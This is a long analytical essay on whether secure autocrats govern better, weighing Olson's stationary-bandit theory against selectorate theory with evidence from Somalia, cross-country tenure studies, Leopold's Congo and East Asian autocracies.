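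Money and food from abroad are another possible explanation. StrategyPage's *Somalia Thrives With Government Gone* (2009) reported that bandits stole much of the country's food aid and sold it in local markets, which lowered prices, and that money from Somalis abroad kept national income at about two-thirds of its level before the collapse. StrategyPage is a military news site and a weak source for such figures. But if the figures are roughly right, part of the apparent success of statelessness was income earned in countries with functioning governments. Aid is a less convincing explanation, because Barre's government had also received a lot of it.

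The choice of years also favours statelessness. Civil war had begun by 1988, so Leeson's "before" period includes a ruler fighting for survival, whom Olson would have expected to behave badly. The "after" period begins in 2000, which leaves out the war and famine that followed the collapse. It ends before Ethiopia's invasion in December 2006 and the famine of 2011, which killed about a quarter of a million people. Defenders of Leeson's argument can reply that the invasion was an attempt to impose a government, but a country without an army is also easier to invade.

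Perhaps the biggest difficulty is that Somalia was not an anarchy of the kind Olson described. Clan elders settled disputes under customary law, and Powell and colleagues described how Somalis provided basic law and order and a currency without a state. According to StrategyPage, phone companies also had to pay off local warlords, who did not demand too much because they wanted to keep their own phone service.

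These warlords behaved rather like small stationary bandits, so Leeson is comparing one very bad national ruler with a mixture of clans, businesses and local strongmen. The comparison suggests that some rulers are worse than having no central government, but it is little evidence about life with no order at all.

### When a ruler is worth having

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "anarchy". Grossman defined it as a condition in which nobody can enforce collective decisions, even by informal social pressure, and Olson compared his ruler with thieves who compete to rob the same victims. A clan with respected elders fits neither description. A ruler who replaces competing thieves may improve matters even if he taxes heavily, but one who replaces elders has to do better than people who already keep some order.

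Leeson and Williamson (2009) argued in *Anarchy and Development* that anarchy is the second-best choice when the only available government is unconstrained. This claim is too general. In Grossman's model, it is true when robbery is moderately effective but false when robbery is very effective. The FDLR raided Congolese villagers once it could no longer tax them, and for those villagers a heavy regular tax was probably the safer of two bad options.

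Any ruler is better than none if the alternative is constant plunder and his subjects can hide enough from him, or leave easily enough, to limit what he takes. Without such limits, he may take more than the robbers did, even if he protects his subjects from all of them.

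## Country statistics: do rulers who last longer govern better?

If Olson was right about time horizons, property should be safer and incomes should grow faster under autocrats who expect to stay in power than under those who expect to fall. Economists have tested this with data on dozens of countries and reached opposite conclusions, partly because nobody can observe what a ruler expects.

### What the figures leave out

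Researchers can observe how long a ruler has been in power, but this is a poor substitute for how long he expects to stay. A dictator may be founding a dynasty in his second year or dying in his thirtieth.

Rulers who have lasted are usually safer from overthrow than new ones, but this does not mean any of them has become safer. Suppose half of all new dictators are skilled and face a 5% risk of overthrow each year, while the other half are unskilled and face a 30% risk. The average risk in the first year is 17.5%. After five years, most of the unskilled ones have been overthrown and the average has fallen to 9.5%, although no individual's risk has changed. If the skilled dictators also run better economies, long tenure and good government will be correlated even if time horizons have no effect.

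Good performance can also keep a ruler in office. John Londregan and Keith Poole found in 1991 that coups were less likely where incomes were higher and had been growing. If countries prosper more under long-lasting dictators, it may therefore be because prosperity kept those dictators in power, and not because they governed better when they expected to last, as Olson's theory says.

The growth figures come from governments, and autocrats have more freedom to invent them. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, checked them against satellite measurements of light at night, which governments cannot edit. Countries usually get brighter as their economies grow, so two similar countries that brighten by the same amount should report similar growth. Between 1992 and 2013, autocracies reported more growth than democracies for the same increase in light,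 according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the research. Martinez estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so that a true rate of 2% is reported as 2.7%.

The gap remained after Martinez accounted for many differences in economic structure that might make autocracies produce less light for each dollar earned. It also widened when governments had more reason to exaggerate, which such differences would not easily explain. His working paper (2017) lists these times as years of low growth, years before elections and the period after a country stops qualifying for foreign aid.

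A ruler who has spent twenty years removing independent officials may find it easier to exaggerate results than one who took power last year, which would make long tenure look better than it is. If every autocrat instead exaggerated by the same proportion, researchers could still tell which ones had done best.

### The test by Olson's own group

Olson and three colleagues avoided this problem by studying the security of property instead of growth. Clague, Keefer and colleagues (1996), in *Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies*, used six measures from 1969 to 1990:

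- the share of a country's money that people keep in banks instead of in cash;
- ratings of the risk of expropriation, broken contracts and corruption from the International Country Risk Guide, a service for foreign investors;
- similar ratings from another firm, Business Environmental Risk Intelligence;
- bankers' opinions of whether the government will repay its debts;
- the rate at which inflation reduces the value of the currency;
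- the gap between the official exchange rate and the black-market rate.

The first measure is the share of money that people hold in forms other than notes and coins. If they hold 100 units of money and 30 of them are cash, the measure is 0.7. A bank deposit is a promise to pay, so people keep more cash when they doubt that courts will enforce promises or fear that the government will seize deposits. The ratings are less informative about how rulers treat ordinary subjects, because a dictator can treat foreign mining companies well while he robs his own farmers.

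Clague and colleagues used an autocrat's years in power as a stand-in for his time horizon. To justify this, they calculated that between 1948 and 1982 the risk of a coup attempt was 32% in a ruler's first year, 20% in his second, and below 10% in most years after the sixth. They argued that officers obey an autocrat because each expects the others to, and that this expectation grows stronger the longer they have all obeyed.

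When each country was compared with itself over time, five of the six measures improved significantly as an autocrat's years in power increased. The sixth, bankers' opinions, also improved, but by too little to rule out chance. The gains were modest. Between an autocrat's second and tenth years in power, the share of money in banks rose by about 2 percentage points and the Country Risk Guide rating rose by 0.8 points out of 50.

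An elected leader's years in office had no similar effect. This fits the theory, because courts and legislatures should protect property whether or not a prime minister expects to win again. The effect was also stronger among autocrats with no effective legislature than among those with a partly effective one.

The age of a democracy seemed to matter more than the tenure of its leaders. The table gives the predicted scores for a country with an income of $2,500 per person in 1980.

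| Measure | Autocrat, year 2 | Autocrat, year 25 | Democracy, year 2 | Democracy, year 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of money kept in banks | 73% | 75% | 77% | 81% |
| Country Risk Guide rating (0–50) | 16.7 | 20.1 | 6.3 | 19.7 |
| Business Environmental Risk rating (0–16) | 7.4 | 8.0 | 5.1 | 7.3 |
| Bankers' credit rating (0–100) | 38 | 44 | 59 | 62 |

Clague and colleagues concluded that long-lasting democracies protect property better than any other kind of government. The table supports a weaker claim, because a 25-year-old democracy scores slightly lower on both investor ratings than an autocrat who has ruled for 25 years, though it scores higher on the first and last measures and on the two that the table omits. However, democracies can last much longer than 25 years, which a single autocrat rarely can.

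Twenty-one countries changed between autocracy and democracy during the period, some more than once. On three of the six measures, these countries protected property significantly better as autocracies than as democracies. Several had become democracies amid high inequality and political violence, so the change of government may not have caused the difference.

To test for survivor bias, the group added the total length of each autocrat's reign to their estimates. This distinguished a man in his third year who would eventually rule for thirty from one who would soon fall. If the whole pattern arose because skilled rulers last longer, total length should have had an effect and years in power so far should not. Total length never had a significant effect, while years so far still had one on three of the six measures. This is fairly good evidence that something changes as an autocrat settles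 in, but it cannot show that the change is in his time horizon, since he may also be learning how to govern.

### The same years in power, the opposite prediction

Papaioannou and van Zanden (2014), in *The dictator effect*, found that longer rule was associated with slower growth, higher inflation and worse institutions. The pattern was especially strong in young states and in Africa and the Near East. The earlier version (2012) covered 58 countries in those two regions from 1960 to 2009.

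That version charted income per person under four long-serving rulers: Félix Houphouët-Boigny of Ivory Coast, Mobutu of Zaire, Muammar Gaddafi of Libya and Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe. Income held up or rose early in most of their reigns, but later fell sharply in all four countries. In 2008, after almost forty years of Gaddafi's rule, Libyan income per person was a third of its level in the mid-1960s. Oil prices had a lot to do with Libya's rise and fall. Four chosen cases prove little, but the wider statistics were consistent with them.

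In 2012 Papaioannou and van Zanden suggested that a dictator's time horizon shrinks as he ages, so that a stationary bandit turns into a roving one. Clague and colleagues had assumed that it lengthens as he consolidates power. Both groups drew on Olson's theory and measured years in power, but they expected opposite results, so supporters could have claimed either result for the theory. Researchers cannot use years in power to test it without separate evidence of how long the ruler expects to stay.

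Both findings could still be correct, because property might become safer while a dictator consolidates his power and less safe after he has stayed too long. Most of the fall in coup risk comes in a ruler's first six years. Clague and colleagues used the logarithm of tenure, which gives the move from year 2 to year 10 the same weight as the move from year 10 to year 50. Their estimates therefore depend heavily on the early years, and a logarithmic curve that rises at first cannot later fall. Papaioannou and van Zanden were more interested in presidents who had lasted beyond eight or ten years.

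Part of the conflict remains. Clague and colleagues found that currencies held their value better the longer autocrats stayed in power, while Papaioannou and van Zanden found that inflation rose. The two studies cover different regions and decades, and the first left out most communist countries.

The published version of *The dictator effect* attributes the decline to poor information and to the effect of power on a dictator's personality. People tell him what he wants to hear, he stops trusting them, and his decisions get worse. One could test whether a shrinking time horizon is the cause instead by looking at rulers who took power young and have chosen an heir. If their governments deteriorate as much as those of old rulers without heirs, time horizons are probably not the reason.

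### Horizons the ruler did not choose

A better test would use differences in expected tenure that a ruler's own policies did not create, for example by predicting how long he will last from facts already fixed when he takes power. Clague and colleagues tried this using each autocrat's age on taking power and the length of his predecessor's reign, but these explained only about 12% of the variation in how long autocrats lasted. Only two results were statistically significant, and they conflicted. Longer predicted tenure was associated with a sounder currency but also with less money in banks. Because the predictions were so poor, these results are not strong evidence against the theory, but they do not support it either.

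Goldberg's *Bankers, Bandits, and a Folk Theorem* compares two men whom James II of England appointed in turn to govern New England, with essentially the same absolute powers. Joseph Dudley, a local man, took office in May 1686. He and several members of his council backed a private bank that would issue notes to landowners who mortgaged their land, and they took leading positions in it. Sir Edmund Andros, an outsider, replaced him that December. Andros told landowners throughout the region that their titles were invalid and that they would have to petition him for new ones. He also confiscated beached whales and treasure from shipwrecks. The bank's partners gave up in July 1688.

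Goldberg treats Dudley as the stationary bandit and Andros as the roving one. A ruler who will soon leave has no use for land, but he can threaten to take it and charge the owners for giving it back. The case fits Olson's idea of a stake in the future, but tenure is a poor measure of that stake here. Dudley knew from his commission that his presidency was temporary, yet he had reason to respect land titles because he expected to keep living and doing business in Massachusetts under someone else's government.

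*Ruling elites' rotation and asset ownership* (Polishchuk and Syunyaev, 2015) makes this a general argument. Members of an elite who own property and may lose power will want property to be secure, because they will need that protection once they are out. Insecure power then encourages restraint, whereas Olson expected it to encourage theft. The argument works best for owners of land and factories. A dictator who can move his fortune abroad has much less reason to care how his successor treats property. New England is also only one comparison, and Dudley, who stood to profit from the bank, governed for just seven months and had little time to do damage.

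### When leaders die in office

Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken (2005) used leaders' deaths to test whether individual rulers affect economic growth. A leader who is voted out or overthrown may have fallen because the economy was failing, so a later rise in growth could be a recovery that would have happened anyway. A heart attack or a plane crash is much less likely to depend on the state of the economy. Jones and Olken therefore looked only at leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, and checked whether growth changed more around those deaths than it would have by chance.

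Economic growth changed after a leader's death when the leader was an autocrat, but not when he was a democrat. The test behind this finding detects changes in either direction. If growth rises from 0% to 4% after one dictator dies and falls from 4% to 0% after another, the average change is zero, but both deaths mattered. Jones wrote in 2008 that whether leaders can be good, bad or both remained an open question.

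This finding is a problem for any theory that explains autocrats' behaviour by their incentives alone. If every secure ruler had the same reason to promote growth and acted on it, replacing one with another would change little. Olson's defenders can partly answer that a death also changes the ruler's time horizon. A man who ruled securely for twenty years may be succeeded by one who is unsure whether the army will obey him. Some of the change in growth could come from the successor's insecurity and some from differences in ability or character, and data on the deaths alone cannot show how much each contributes.

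### Democracy, personal rule and growth

Most research on government and growth has compared democracies with autocracies, and early studies found no reliable difference. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) concluded that becoming a democracy raises income. It compared each country with itself over time, accounting for worldwide changes in each year and for the country's income in the previous four years. It included past income because governments often fall during economic slumps, and an ordinary recovery could otherwise look like an effect of the new government.

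In *The Personalist Penalty*, Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) repeated this analysis with eight ways of classifying countries as democracies or autocracies. Under five of them, moving to autocracy reduced income per person by 0.5% to 0.8% in the first year. The other three showed no significant difference.

They then divided the autocracies into personalist and institutionalised ones. In a personalist autocracy, one man or a small elite holds power with few restraints, as Mobutu did in Zaire. In an institutionalised one, such as Mexico under its long-ruling party, a party or some other organisation limits the leader. Average growth from 1961 to 2010 was 2.4% a year in democracies, 2.3% in institutionalised autocracies and 1.4% in personalist ones. An extra percentage point of growth each year for fifty years makes a country 64% richer than it would otherwise have been.

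Blattman and colleagues used six measures of personal rule. On two of them, a move from democracy to a personalist autocracy reduced income by about 1% in the first year, while a move to an institutionalised autocracy had no clear effect. The other four showed no significant loss under either kind of autocracy. The measures often differ on who counts as a personal ruler, and they classify Mao inconsistently. Blattman and colleagues therefore conclude only that where autocracy reduces growth, the loss is concentrated under personal rule. Their paper, revised in January 2026, has not yet been peer reviewed.

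Olson would have expected a single ruler who takes a large share of national income to have a strong interest in growth. Blattman and colleagues suggested that personal rulers may have shorter horizons, but they still found lower growth under such rulers after accounting for the leader's tenure. They also measured personal rule by the leader's hold on offices and his freedom from military and party limits. By that measure, private investment was lower under personal rulers than in institutionalised autocracies, and the yearly chance of riots was about 9 percentage points higher. Investors may hold back because nobody around the ruler can make him keep a promise. A ruling party also gives a ruler more supporters to satisfy, which may matter separately.

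The older study by Olson's group similarly hints that a secure ruling family or party may protect property better than a secure individual ruler. Clague and colleagues also counted how long a ruling family or party had held power, even if the leader had changed. On five of the six measures, property rights improved more with the group's years in power than with the individual's. *Property rights in dictatorships* likewise reports that monarchies protect property relatively well, and attributes this to their rulers' longer time horizons.

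Misreported growth weakens the finding that institutionalised autocracies do as well as democracies. If these autocracies exaggerated their growth by the 35% that Martinez estimated, their true average would be about 1.7%, well below the democracies' 2.4%. This correction is rough because his data cover a shorter period. Comparing each country with itself over time does not solve the problem, because a government may start to exaggerate when it becomes autocratic. The finding that growth is lower under personal rule is less vulnerable. Misreporting could produce it only if personal rulers exaggerated less than other autocrats, and Blattman and colleagues found no consistent evidence that they did.

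| Study | Measure of horizon | Outcome | Direction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clague and colleagues | Autocrat's years in power so far | Security of property and contracts | Better with time | Years in power may reflect experience or skill |
| Clague and colleagues, second method | Tenure predicted from age and predecessor's reign | The same | Mixed | Very poor predictions |
| Papaioannou and van Zanden | Leader's years in power so far | Growth, inflation, institutions | Worse with time | Horizon may be growing or shrinking |
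| Goldberg | Ruler's future in the colony after office | Respect for land titles | Better with a longer future | Only two rulers |
| Jones and Olken | None (deaths in office) | Growth | Changes under autocrats, either way | Cannot separate horizon from character |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | None (democracy or autocracy) | Income per person | Higher after democratisation | Treats all autocracies alike |
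| Blattman and colleagues | None (concentration of power) | Income per person | Lower under personal rule, on some measures | Measures disagree about who is a personal ruler |

### Living under one ruler

Average growth can hide how badly some people fare under rulers they cannot choose. Suppose every country in one group grows by 2% a year. In another group, half the countries grow by 6% and half shrink by 2%, so average growth is also 2%. After thirty years, people in the first group are about 80% richer. In the second group, people in the growing countries are almost six times as rich as they were, while those in the shrinking countries have lost 45% of their income.

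Average income is higher in the second group, and an investor with money in all its countries would do very well. But a person who lives in one of them cannot offset his own losses with the gains of people under a better dictator, and if he was already poor, losing 45% may mean that he cannot feed his children.

Actual autocracies resemble the second group more than democracies do. Blattman and colleagues found that yearly growth varied much more in both kinds of autocracy than in democracies. Some of that variation comes from oil prices, harvests and wars, which can make a country's growth vary under the same ruler. But evidence from leaders' deaths suggests that some of it depends on who is in charge. The autocracies include Singapore and China, which have had some of the fastest episodes of growth on record, but also Mobutu's Zaire.

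Differences between rulers matter more when rulers are secure. Suppose income falls by 2% a year under a bad ruler. If he has a 20% chance of losing power each year, he will last five years on average, and five years of decline will reduce his subjects' income by about a tenth. If the chance is only 5%, he will last twenty years on average, and twenty years of decline will reduce their income by a third. Even if Olson was right that security improves the typical autocrat, it also keeps the worst ones in power longer.

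## Whether the number of supporters matters more than the time horizon

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow argued in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003) that some rulers may last a long time and govern badly for the same reason. No ruler can hold a country alone, so they started with the supporters he has to keep. In their theory, the number of these supporters determines what he spends public money on, and how easily he can replace them determines how much he has to spend.

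### Coalitions and selectorates

The winning coalition is the people whose support a ruler needs to stay in power. The selectorate is the larger group from which he can choose them. In a democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the winning coalition is enough voters to elect a government. In a monarchy or a military junta, both groups are small. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001) pointed out that any citizen has some chance of rising to influence in an autocracy that holds rigged elections with universal suffrage. Such an autocracy's selectorate may therefore include millions of people, while its ruler depends on a few generals and ministers.

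A ruler can reward his supporters with public goods or with private ones, such as a monopoly, a bribe or permission to steal. Suppose he has 1,000 to spend, and a public good that uses all of it would be worth 2 to each person. If he has ten supporters, he can give each of them 100 instead, and they will prefer the money. If he has 400 supporters, he can still give each 2.50. Supporters prefer the public good only when there are more than 500 of them, because each one's share of the money is then less than 2.

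The size of the population does not affect this calculation. In a country of a million people, the public good would be worth 2 million in total, and a ruler with ten supporters would still hand out the 1,000 in cash.

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) gives a similar example in which the public good is worth 20 to each person, which lowers the threshold to 50. Actual rulers supply both kinds of reward, and in the full model the mix shifts towards public goods as the coalition grows.

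### Why replaceable supporters are cheap

The ruler can keep his supporters without spending the whole 1,000, because they are much surer of their future income if they stay with him. A challenger can promise all 1,000 to the people who help him take power this year, but he cannot promise to keep them on afterwards. Once in office, he will choose the people he likes best. If he needs W supporters and can pick them from a selectorate of S, a defector's chance of a lasting place is W/S.

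In a simplified version of the model, all rewards are private, R is the yearly budget, and δ is the supporters' discount factor. If the ruler pays his coalition m a year, his offer is worth m/(1 − δ) to them in total. The challenger's offer is worth R this year plus a W/S chance of the usual payment in every later year. The ruler has to pay just enough to make the two offers equal:

m = R(1 − δ)/(1 − δW/S)

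The table shows what ten supporters cost a ruler with a budget of 1,000.

| Supporters' discount factor | Selectorate of 20 | Selectorate of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 667 | 503 |
| 0.9 | 182 | 101 |
| 0.97 | 58 | 30 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, a larger selectorate cuts what the ruler must spend to stay in power from 182 to 101, leaving him 899. His ministers accept less because they know many other people could take their jobs. This is one reason an autocrat might want universal suffrage and rigged elections.

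Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues concluded that "patience is not a virtue", because the more patient a ruler's supporters are, the less he has to pay them. Patient supporters care more about the future income they would lose by defecting.

Public goods weaken a ruler's hold on his supporters. If all the rewards were public, a supporter who lost his place would lose nothing, and the ruler would have to spend the full 1,000 to match a challenger. A leader with a large coalition therefore supplies more public goods and finds it harder to stay in office.

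### Where the theory contradicts Olson

Olson expected security to make a ruler govern better. In selectorate theory, supporters dare not leave a ruler who has a small coalition and a large selectorate, so he is secure and can give everyone less. The two theories make different predictions about four changes.

| Change | Olson and McGuire | Selectorate theory |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler becomes more likely to survive and needs as many supporters as before | Less confiscation, more investment | No improvement, and fewer public goods if he is safer because his supporters are more loyal |
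| He needs more supporters, but his expected reign stays the same | No change, unless the new supporters earn a larger share of market income | More public goods |
| The selectorate grows and the coalition does not | Better government, if he is safer as a result | Longer rule and worse government |
| The coalition stays the same size but earns more of the country's market income | Lower taxes, more public goods | No change in the basic model |

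Suppose one ruler depends on ten landowners who earn a third of the country's income, and another depends on 10,000 soldiers who live entirely on their pay. McGuire and Olson would expect the first ruler to govern better, because the landowners lose a lot when the economy shrinks. Selectorate theory predicts that the second will, because there are too many soldiers to bribe generously.

Much of the disagreement comes from the basic selectorate model's assumption that the ruler's budget is the same every year whatever he does. Under that assumption, a public good can never bring in revenue. Suppose instead that the public good in the example raised the taxable income of a million people by 2 each, and that the ruler collected a third of the increase. He would spend 1,000 and get back about 667,000. A ruler with ten supporters would buy it, because he could then pay them much more.

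The number of supporters therefore matters most for things people value but that bring in little tax, such as care for the old or a court that hears complaints against officials. When Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues added taxes to their model, they expected a ruler with a small coalition to maximise revenue, as Olson's autocrat does, and to spend it on his supporters.

Both theories can be partly right. A ruler's time horizon may determine whether he protects the farms and ports that bring him revenue, while the size of his coalition may determine who gets that revenue. If so, a secure ruler with few supporters would have a productive economy but neglect his subjects.

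Olson could still be right even if long-serving rulers govern worse, because needing few supporters could both keep rulers in power longer and make them govern worse. A fair test would compare rulers who need the same number of supporters but expect to stay in power for different lengths of time.

Rulers can also change how many supporters they need. In the theory Smith (2022) describes, a leader who mainly fears a popular uprising widens his coalition, while one who mainly fears a coup shrinks it. An insecure ruler may therefore govern better or worse, depending on whom he fears. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith added that a ruler facing revolt may either restrict public goods such as freedom of assembly or supply more of them, depending partly on where his revenue comes from.

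### One king in two countries

Leopold II seems to offer an unusually good comparison because he ruled two countries at once. He was king of the Belgians from 1865 to 1909 and, from 1885 to 1908, also the absolute ruler and effective owner of the Congo Free State in central Africa.

In Belgium, Leopold II's ministers needed a majority in parliament, and an 1893 reform gave every adult man a vote and some men more than one. In the Congo, he ruled by decree. He needed officers, officials and investors, but no Congolese person had any formal say in whether he stayed in power.

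Belgium industrialised and had a free press and elected governments. In the Congo, Leopold claimed the forests and their produce for his state and required villagers to collect wild rubber. Soldiers and company guards took hostages, flogged people and killed them when villages did not deliver enough. Many historians believe the population fell by millions, but their estimates are rough because nobody had taken a census.

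In a 2007 article, Bueno de Mesquita used this contrast as evidence for selectorate theory and against an explanation based on racism. The same man treated two populations very differently, and he depended on the support of many people in one place and few in the other. Mobutu, who later ruled the same territory with a small circle of supporters, also enriched himself while the country grew poorer.

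The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Leopold was not free to choose how to treat the Belgians. Parliament and the courts would have stopped him from sending armed men to collect rubber from them. The fact that others could overrule him in Belgium is a larger difference than the number of supporters he had to pay. Racism is also a plausible part of the explanation, since it helped Europeans accept forced labour in Africa that they would not have accepted at home.

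Leopold is still a serious problem for the village monarchist's comparison of a king with a house owner, because he owned the Congo far more completely than Belgium but treated it much worse.

### Was Leopold's horizon long?

A defender of Olson could answer that Leopold did not expect to keep the Congo, even though the major powers recognised his rule in 1885 without setting an end date and he held the territory for 23 years. His only son had died in childhood, and in 1889 he made a will leaving the Congo to Belgium. In 1890 the Belgian state lent him 25 million francs in return for the right to annex it about ten years later. Belgium let the option pass in 1901, but a British consul's report on the atrocities, published in 1904, made annexation more likely.

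Even a ten-year horizon can be too short to protect something that grows slowly. Suppose a rubber vine yields 100 if collectors cut it down, or 10 a year if they tap it carefully. With a discount factor of 0.97, tapping is worth 333 to an owner who will keep the forest forever, but only about 88 to one who expects to collect ten times and then lose it, so the second owner will cut the vine. By contrast, a horizon of a few months could be enough to stop the FDLR from plundering a village, because a village pays taxes every month.

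Leopold had another reason to hurry, because rubber trees planted in Asia were eventually going to undercut wild rubber. Even a completely secure owner might sell as much as possible before the price falls. Leopold's employees had even shorter horizons. The companies paid agents partly according to how much rubber the agents collected, and an agent who expected to go home in a few years had little reason to care whether the vines or the villagers survived after he left.

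Leopold's time horizon in the Congo was probably shorter than his legal position suggested, but fear of losing the colony probably didn't cause the violence. Forced rubber collection expanded mainly in the 1890s, as demand for tyres grew, rather than after 1904, when he had the most reason to expect annexation. We can't tell from this case how much his horizon mattered, because his coalition was small throughout.

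Sara Lowes and Eduardo Montero (2021) found evidence of lasting harm in the areas where Leopold's government granted rubber concessions to private companies. Officials had drawn the borders of the northern concessions arbitrarily, so people on either side should have been similar beforehand. They found that people inside the old borders today have less education, less wealth and worse health than people outside them. Village chiefs there provide fewer public goods and are more likely to have inherited their position than to have been elected. However, people inside the former concessions are more trusting and more willing to share income.

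This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of Belgium with the Congo, but it shows only that handing villages to rubber companies did lasting damage. The people on both sides of the border lived under the same king, who had the same supporters and the same expected reign, so the finding does not show that a larger coalition or a longer horizon would have prevented the damage.

When Belgium took over in 1908, the Congo's rulers became answerable to a parliament elected by many people, none of them Congolese. The worst abuses of the rubber system declined, but colonial rule lasted another half-century. The Congolese were in the position of McGuire's colony, so the size of the ruling coalition gave them little protection.

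### The dispute over the statistics

Nobody has a list of each ruler's essential supporters, so researchers have to estimate coalition size indirectly. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues built the original measure, which had only five levels, from ratings of how each country chose its leader and how openly people could compete for power. Their measure of the selectorate had three levels and was based on how each country chose its legislature. They found that countries with larger coalitions had higher incomes, faster growth, more civil liberties and better public health.

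Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found a serious error in these tests. Countries with high coalition scores also tended to have high democracy scores (the correlation was 0.8), so if such countries have better hospitals, either one could be the reason. An ordinary regression separates the two by using the cases in which they differ. The original tests instead kept only the part of the democracy score that coalition and selectorate size could not predict, so everything coalition size shared with democracy was attributed to coalition size. Clarke and Stone proved that this has the same effect on the estimate as leaving democracy out.

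Clarke and Stone corrected the error and re-estimated 70 results. In 28 cases, coalition size was no longer statistically significant, and in another five it had a significant effect in the opposite direction. The original method had exaggerated the effect in 64 of the 70. The book had claimed that living under the largest coalition instead of the smallest added nearly 13.5 years to life expectancy, which they thought was more than four times too high. For government spending, the effect changed from positive to negative.

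However, democracy may help people because it makes leaders depend on more supporters. If so, controlling for an overall democracy score removes part of the effect that the theory is about. In *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) accepted that they had made the error, but ran new tests that controlled only for the parts of democracy not in their coalition measure. Coalition size had the predicted effect on 28 of 31 public and private goods, and for 25 of them it explained more of the variation than the other parts of democracy did.

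The reply restores support for the claim that coalition size predicts policy, but it still relies on a crude measure of coalition size. Clarke and Stone had also tried a different measure of the coalition's size relative to the selectorate, and found only two significant results for the theory and ten against it. Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, remained sceptical after the reply because its measure was so closely tied to political competition and political rights.

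In their 2015 review, *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, Gallagher and Hanson wrote that it is often unclear who belongs to an autocracy's selectorate or winning coalition, because formal rules for replacing the leader may not exist or may not matter. This is a particular problem for a comparison with Olson, whose theory is about autocrats. A measure that mostly separates democracies from dictatorships is little help in judging whether a dictator with 500 essential supporters governs better than one with 50.

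In *A new indicator of coalition size*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) replaced the old measure of coalition size with one based on V-Dem, a large database of political institutions. They compared the new measure with eight standard measures of regime type by how well each accounted for 30 kinds of government policy. But even if the measure predicts policy well, the number of supporters may not be the reason, because countries with broad coalitions usually have independent courts and newspapers too.

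### Years in power with the same coalition

A newer study, *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026), comes closer to comparing the two theories. It covers 165 countries from 1970 to 2019 and estimates the effect of a leader's years in power separately from the effect of coalition size.

They expected leaders to get worse with time. A new leader takes support from anyone who offers it, then gradually learns whom he can trust and replaces the rest. Two of Fidel Castro's 21 original ministers were gone by the end of 1959, and he replaced four more in 1960. Early supporters know they may soon lose their places, so the leader has to reward them well. Those who keep their places become surer of their future and more willing to put down a revolt. The leader can then spend less on them and on everyone else.

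The results fitted this account. As leaders stayed longer, they provided fewer public goods, restricted assembly and the press more, and used more torture. Coalition size mattered much more than time in office. The table expresses the estimated changes in standard deviations, a measure of how much countries and years usually differ from one another.

| Outcome | Coalition score rises from 0.4 to 0.8 | Leader goes from year 1 to year 10 |
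|---|---|---|
| Total rewards | Rises by about 1 | Falls by about 0.13 |
| Public goods | Rise by about 0.4 | Fall by about 0.1 |
| Freedom of assembly | Rises by 1.2 | Falls by about 0.2 |

The public goods measure records whether political groups have equal access to public services, so a government that gives everyone very little can score well. The effects of tenure were not statistically significant when spending on health, education and defence replaced this measure. The public goods and freedom measures also come from V-Dem, which relies heavily on experts' ratings. An expert's general opinion of a government could therefore influence both its coalition score and its policy scores, which would make the link between them look stronger than it is.

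This is good evidence that leaders who stay longer do not usually become more generous. It is weaker evidence against Olson, because years in power are a poor guide to how long a leader expects to stay. Melnick and colleagues also assume that leaders maximise their gains one period at a time and never invest for the future, so a longer horizon cannot improve a leader's behaviour in their model.

Their findings are also compatible with those of Olson's own group, which found that property became somewhat safer the longer autocrats stayed in power. A dictator in his tenth year may, for example, respect bank deposits but ban demonstrations. Gilli and Li (2021) offered another explanation for why dictators' policies get worse, based on differences in what members of the selectorate know about the dictator.

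### Small coalitions that govern well

East Asia is the hardest region for selectorate theory to explain. South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore grew very fast under narrow ruling groups, and China and Vietnam later did the same under communist parties. Gallagher and Hanson argued that, under the theory, we would expect the communist countries to look more like North Korea.

Gallagher and Hanson blamed two of the theory's assumptions. The theory treats all supporters as wanting the same things, but a coalition of exporters wants ports and educated workers, while a coalition of landlords may not. It also combines economic public goods, such as roads and schools, with political ones, such as a free press. A ruler in the model can't build schools while banning newspapers, although many actual rulers have done both. They thought that East Asian governments had also served people outside the coalition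 for fear of revolt.

In *Making Autocracy Work* (2007), Timothy Besley and Masayuki Kudamatsu offered a different explanation for successful autocracies. They argued that an autocracy can govern well when the people around the leader can remove him for bad performance and still keep their own power. If they would lose power with him, they have to protect him however badly he governs.

Suppose the leader's supporters earn 10 a year under a bad leader and 14 under a good one, and a replacement is equally likely to be either. If they remove a bad leader and keep their positions, they can expect to earn 12. If they lose their positions, they get nothing. They gain by removing him only if their chance of keeping their positions is above 83%. If they earn only 4 under a bad leader, they can expect 9 under a replacement, so a chance above 44% is enough.

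In selectorate theory, a supporter who defects has a W/S chance of a place in the next leader's coalition, where W is the number of supporters a leader needs and S is the size of the selectorate, the group they are drawn from. With ten supporters and a selectorate of 1,000, that chance is 1%, so supporters will put up with almost anything. Members of a party that can replace its leader without losing office have much better odds of keeping their positions. The number of supporters may therefore matter less than whether they can act together and keep their positions after the change. This check still depends on the leader needing supporters, so it would not restrain a ruler whose forces needed no human supporters.

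Besley and Kudamatsu found that successful autocracies replaced their leaders more often than unsuccessful ones. They also found that when a leader died of natural causes, the ruling group in successful autocracies was better at choosing a successor without losing power.

If a long personal reign were the main source of good government, we would expect the opposite. Olson's defenders can reply that the long-lived bandit in these countries is the party. That reply is reasonable and fits what Clague and colleagues found about long-lasting ruling groups. But a party whose members can dismiss its leader is very different from the unchecked ruler Olson described.

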